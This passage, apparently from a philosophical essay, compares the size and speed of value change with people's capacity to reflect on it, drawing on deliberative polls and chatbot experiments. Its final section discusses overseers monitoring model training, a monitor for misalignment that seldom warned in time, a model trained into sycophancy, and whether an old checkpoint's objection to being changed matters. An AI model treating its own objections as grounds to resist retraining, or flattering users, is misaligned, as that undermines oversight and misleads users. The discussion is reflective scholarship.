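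Someone can use the same number without being captured. Nguyen imagines wearing a FitBit for a few months and then asking whether he feels better and less clumsy. If he doesn't, he gives it up or adds other goals. Until then, his daily behaviour might be identical to John's and Shelley's, so measuring the size and speed of the change wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Unlike them, he later reconsiders whether the FitBit is helping. Agreeing at the start isn't enough, because people often buy a FitBit so that it will motivate them.

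In a 2022 lecture on what he calls *value collapse*, Nguyen argued that metrics can also weaken people's ability to notice what the metrics leave out. According to a summary from the Royal Institute of Philosophy, very clear values narrow people's attention and make it seem that they have nothing more to learn about what matters. A student who looks only at rankings won't discover that she would have loved a school with a legal clinic for the poor. If this is right, the capacity for reflection can shrink while values change slowly, so even a slow change can be very fast relative to that capacity. That would be a reason to compare speed with the capacity for reflection instead of judging changes by speed alone.

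Whole societies can also change without anyone noticing, for example through cohort replacement. People sometimes call this *cultural drift*. In the earlier example about divorce, older people had kept their view and younger people had never held it, so neither group had a change of its own to examine. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found a modest link between birth cohort and hard-to-discuss topics, which suggests that societies may reflect especially little on some of the changes that most need reflection.

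A society can still notice such a change by repeating its surveys, but reversing it would be harder, because the society would have to persuade a generation to give up values it has always held and presumably likes. Mill's argument also applies to the young, who have as much right as their grandparents to work out what they care about. An unnoticed change can be good, as when a prejudice gradually disappears.

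### Four people who change by the same amount

To compare size, speed, and speed relative to the capacity for reflection, suppose four people each move two points on one value. The amount of change each person can review in a year is invented and applies only to this particular change.

| Person | What happens | Speed (points a year) | Change reviewed (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
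| Ines | Has a child. Benevolence rises within a month, and thirty years later she is still glad. | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Jonas | Joins a cult that keeps him short of sleep and away from his friends. Conformity rises within a month. | 24 | 0.02 | 1,200 |
| Karin | Wants to care more about strangers. She volunteers, and asks herself every year whether to go on. Universalism rises over ten years. | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
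| Lars | Works for a firm that ranks its staff by sales. Achievement rises over ten years, and he doesn't notice. | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

Most of us would worry about Jonas and Lars. Size doesn't distinguish them from the others, because it is the same for all four. If we go by speed, we worry about Jonas and Ines but not Lars. If we go by the ratio, we worry about Jonas and Lars but not Karin, though we also wrongly worry about Ines more than Lars.

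The ratio has some merit as a measure of risk. Ines took on a large change that she couldn't have stopped halfway, and the good outcome doesn't mean it was safe. But the ratio counts only reflection on a change that is already under way, so it leaves out the years she may have spent deciding whether to have a child. It also leaves out the years of doubt that come before some religious and political conversions that seem sudden and that people endorse for the rest of their lives.

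Lars's case is also a problem for the ratio, although it seems to give the right result for him. He may be a thoughtful man who regularly questions his politics and his marriage but has never questioned his attitude to sales figures. If we measured his general ability to reflect, we might put it at 1 point a year, like Karin's. His ratio would then be 0.2, and we would conclude that he was fine. If we instead give him a low figure because he failed to notice this change, we are only restating that failure as a number. We can use the ratio to identify people like Lars in advance only if we can tell which changes they are likely to miss.

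We can roughly estimate the harm of a mistaken change by multiplying its size by how long it lasts. A two-point mistake that someone corrects after six months adds up to 1 point-year, while a half-point mistake that lasts forty years adds up to 20. Reflection matters because it shortens the time a mistake lasts. If nobody can reverse the change, later reflection can't shorten anything, and the harm then depends on the size of the change, weighted by the moral importance of the value. So I don't think speed relative to the capacity for reflection matters more than size in general. That ratio helps predict whether a mistake will last, and size helps predict how bad it will be while it lasts.

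Kanwal and Tran's proposal comes close to this, partly by accident. They compare a user's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as little contact with the AI system. If d(t) is the distance between the two at time t, they require:

sum of d(t) over all steps ≤ B

d(t) ≤ δ at every step

They describe the first rule as a limit on total change and the second as a limit on its speed. But d(t) is the current distance from the baseline, not the size of the latest change. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the baseline stays fixed. A system that shifts a preference by 0.5 in the first conversation obeys the second rule, while one that shifts it by 0.1 in each conversation breaks the rule at the sixth, despite changing slowly. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much d(t) changes from one step to the next. The first rule isn't quite a limit on total change either.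 A lasting shift keeps adding to the sum, so the rule limits size multiplied by duration, which may be more useful.

The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone who would otherwise have stayed addicted may need an influence that takes her far from that baseline.

### What a weekend of deliberation changes

Deliberative polls give the best evidence on what happens when people change fast and reflect a great deal. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one in September 2019, when more than 500 randomly selected American voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10, then read briefing materials that experts from opposing sides had checked. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed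 with each other. Before they left, they rated the proposals again in private. Nobody asked them to reach agreement, which reduced the pressure to go along with the group. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but stayed at home.

Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals, and they moved significantly closer together on 20 of these. Opinions shifted by up to 40 percentage points among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. In earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

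These are opinions about policies, so some of the change probably came from new beliefs about what the policies would do. Still, they moved forty points in four days, far faster than anything in the Dutch or German panels. Few people would call the weekend manipulation, though anyone who judged it by its speed would find it alarming.

But most of the change didn't last. In a follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. Ten months later, the scores had moved much of the way back to their starting point, and the remaining difference seemed to disappear when compared with the control group.

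The researchers think that people's memories faded and that they returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. That is plausible, but it is hard to decide which of people's opinions to trust. Most of the weekend's changes fail the test if we trust their later opinions, but if we trust the ones they held when they knew the arguments best, the mistake was to change back. I lean towards the second view, though it would be less convincing for a change in deep values, where people learn things from living with the result that they couldn't learn from a briefing.

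Other effects of the weekend did last. A year later, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. They were also following the campaign more closely, and more of them thought their own political opinions were worth listening to. Their general political knowledge had not risen by the end of the weekend but had risen ten months later, so they had presumably kept learning on their own. The two groups had not differed on most knowledge questions at the start. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening. If they are right, the weekend changed people's capacity for reflection for longer than it changed their opinions, so the capacity in the ratio can't be a constant.

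### How could we measure reflective capacity?

Asking people later whether they approve of how they have changed is an unreliable test when the same process produced both the change and the approval. Kanwal and Tran make such approval one of their conditions, and judge a person's whole history by her final preferences. But Jonas, if asked while still in the cult, will say that joining was the best thing he ever did. His approval would mean more if it lasted after some months away from the group, once he had learned how it recruits people, though a researcher would still have to decide how many months are enough.

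Reversibility is easier to test, at least for small things. Someone who suspects that her Fitbit has changed what she values can leave it in a drawer for a month and see whether her interest in the opera comes back. If it doesn't, she may have changed for good reasons, or she may only have lost the habit and the friends she used to go with. Many people can't easily return to their old life to run such a test. For example, a lawyer who regrets what law school did to her values can't easily switch careers.

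A recent experiment suggests that time spent deliberating, though it looks more objective, is a poor guide by itself. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six leading models of 2025. Most discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy group, whose conversations lasted ten minutes on average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The travel group showed no such link. Ten minutes with a chatbot can therefore move opinions in the same direction as days of discussion.

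This doesn't mean that people reflected as much. The average gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in the original polls, but didn't shrink after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more than a group of political opponents would, but they didn't test this. They also warn that quite different processes can lead to similar opinions, and that a deliberative poll isn't a perfect standard, since somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing.

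Exposure to opposing reasons may therefore be more informative than time. A researcher could record how many objections someone heard and whether she answered them. The quality of the reasons seems to matter more than their number. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during a discussion predicted how the group's opinions would shift, and that the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but no stronger when they raised new arguments. We would expect this if people were weighing reasons, although a well-justified speech may also just sound more confident.

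None of these methods tests whether people notice that their values have changed, which Lars failed to do. Researchers could test this by comparing measured changes with people's own reports. After the policy chats, about 44% of participants said that the conversation had changed their views on at least one proposal, and Hewitt and colleagues also have everyone's ratings from before and after. Comparing each person's report with their ratings would show how many people changed their views without realizing it, provided the researchers first allowed for random differences between two ratings. Researchers running a panel for decades could do the same check by asking people how important security was to them ten years ago and comparing the answers with what they said at the time.

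Such measures could show that one person reflects more than another, or that a weekend in Dallas allows more reflection than a chat. But they aren't in units of change reviewed per year, so we can't use them to calculate the ratio of speed to capacity for reflection. For that, researchers would have to shift people's values by known amounts and measure how much of the shift those people noticed, which few ethics committees would allow. For now, it makes more sense to report the speed of a change alongside separate measures of noticing, reasons and reversibility than to combine them into a ratio.

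### Who reflects when a model changes?

A model and the people who oversee it have very different capacities for reflection. During ordinary training, nobody asks the model whether it accepts an adjustment, and what it writes about its values, however thoughtful, doesn't affect the next adjustment unless the developers arrange for that. Without such an arrangement, the model's reflective capacity in the sense used here is zero, so the ratio of speed to reflective capacity is infinite for every change, even a trivial one. The ratio therefore can't distinguish between changes during training if it counts only the model's own reflection.

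Asking the finished model whether it approves raises the same difficulty as asking Jonas. Developers can also ask the old checkpoint and have each model judge the other's answers, which isn't possible with people. An objection from the old checkpoint wouldn't show that the change was bad, because a model with bad preferences might object just as strongly as one with good ones. Whether its objection has any moral weight depends on whether it has mental states at all, which is unresolved.

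Overseers are in a much better position because they can pause training. Suppose a training run goes through 10,000 steps a day, and a full set of tests takes a day. If the overseers let training continue while they test, they learn about a change 10,000 steps after it happened. If they pause to test every 1,000 steps, they are never more than 1,000 steps behind, but 10,000 steps now take eleven days. They can therefore choose how fast the model changes relative to their own reflection, limited by the time and money they are willing to spend. They can also get the old model back exactly by restoring an earlier checkpoint, which no person can do with their own earlier values.

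In training, then, speed matters less than whether anyone notices the change, because even a slow change can reach the public if no test covers it. More frequent tests would have caught the early shift on immigration in Bhatia and colleagues' model, but they wouldn't have helped with the preference data that trained OLMo 3 to give in to users, unless someone had thought to test for that. Even the program that Nghiem and colleagues built to watch for misalignment seldom gave advance warning.

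After release, the users are affected too, and they have none of these advantages. They usually can't bring back the old model, and may not know that anything has changed. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence, so a system that remembers its users and talks to them every day should have to meet stricter standards than one they consult now and then. A developer who discovers a mistake can restore the old checkpoint within hours, but users whose views shifted while they were talking to the new model would have to notice the shift themselves.
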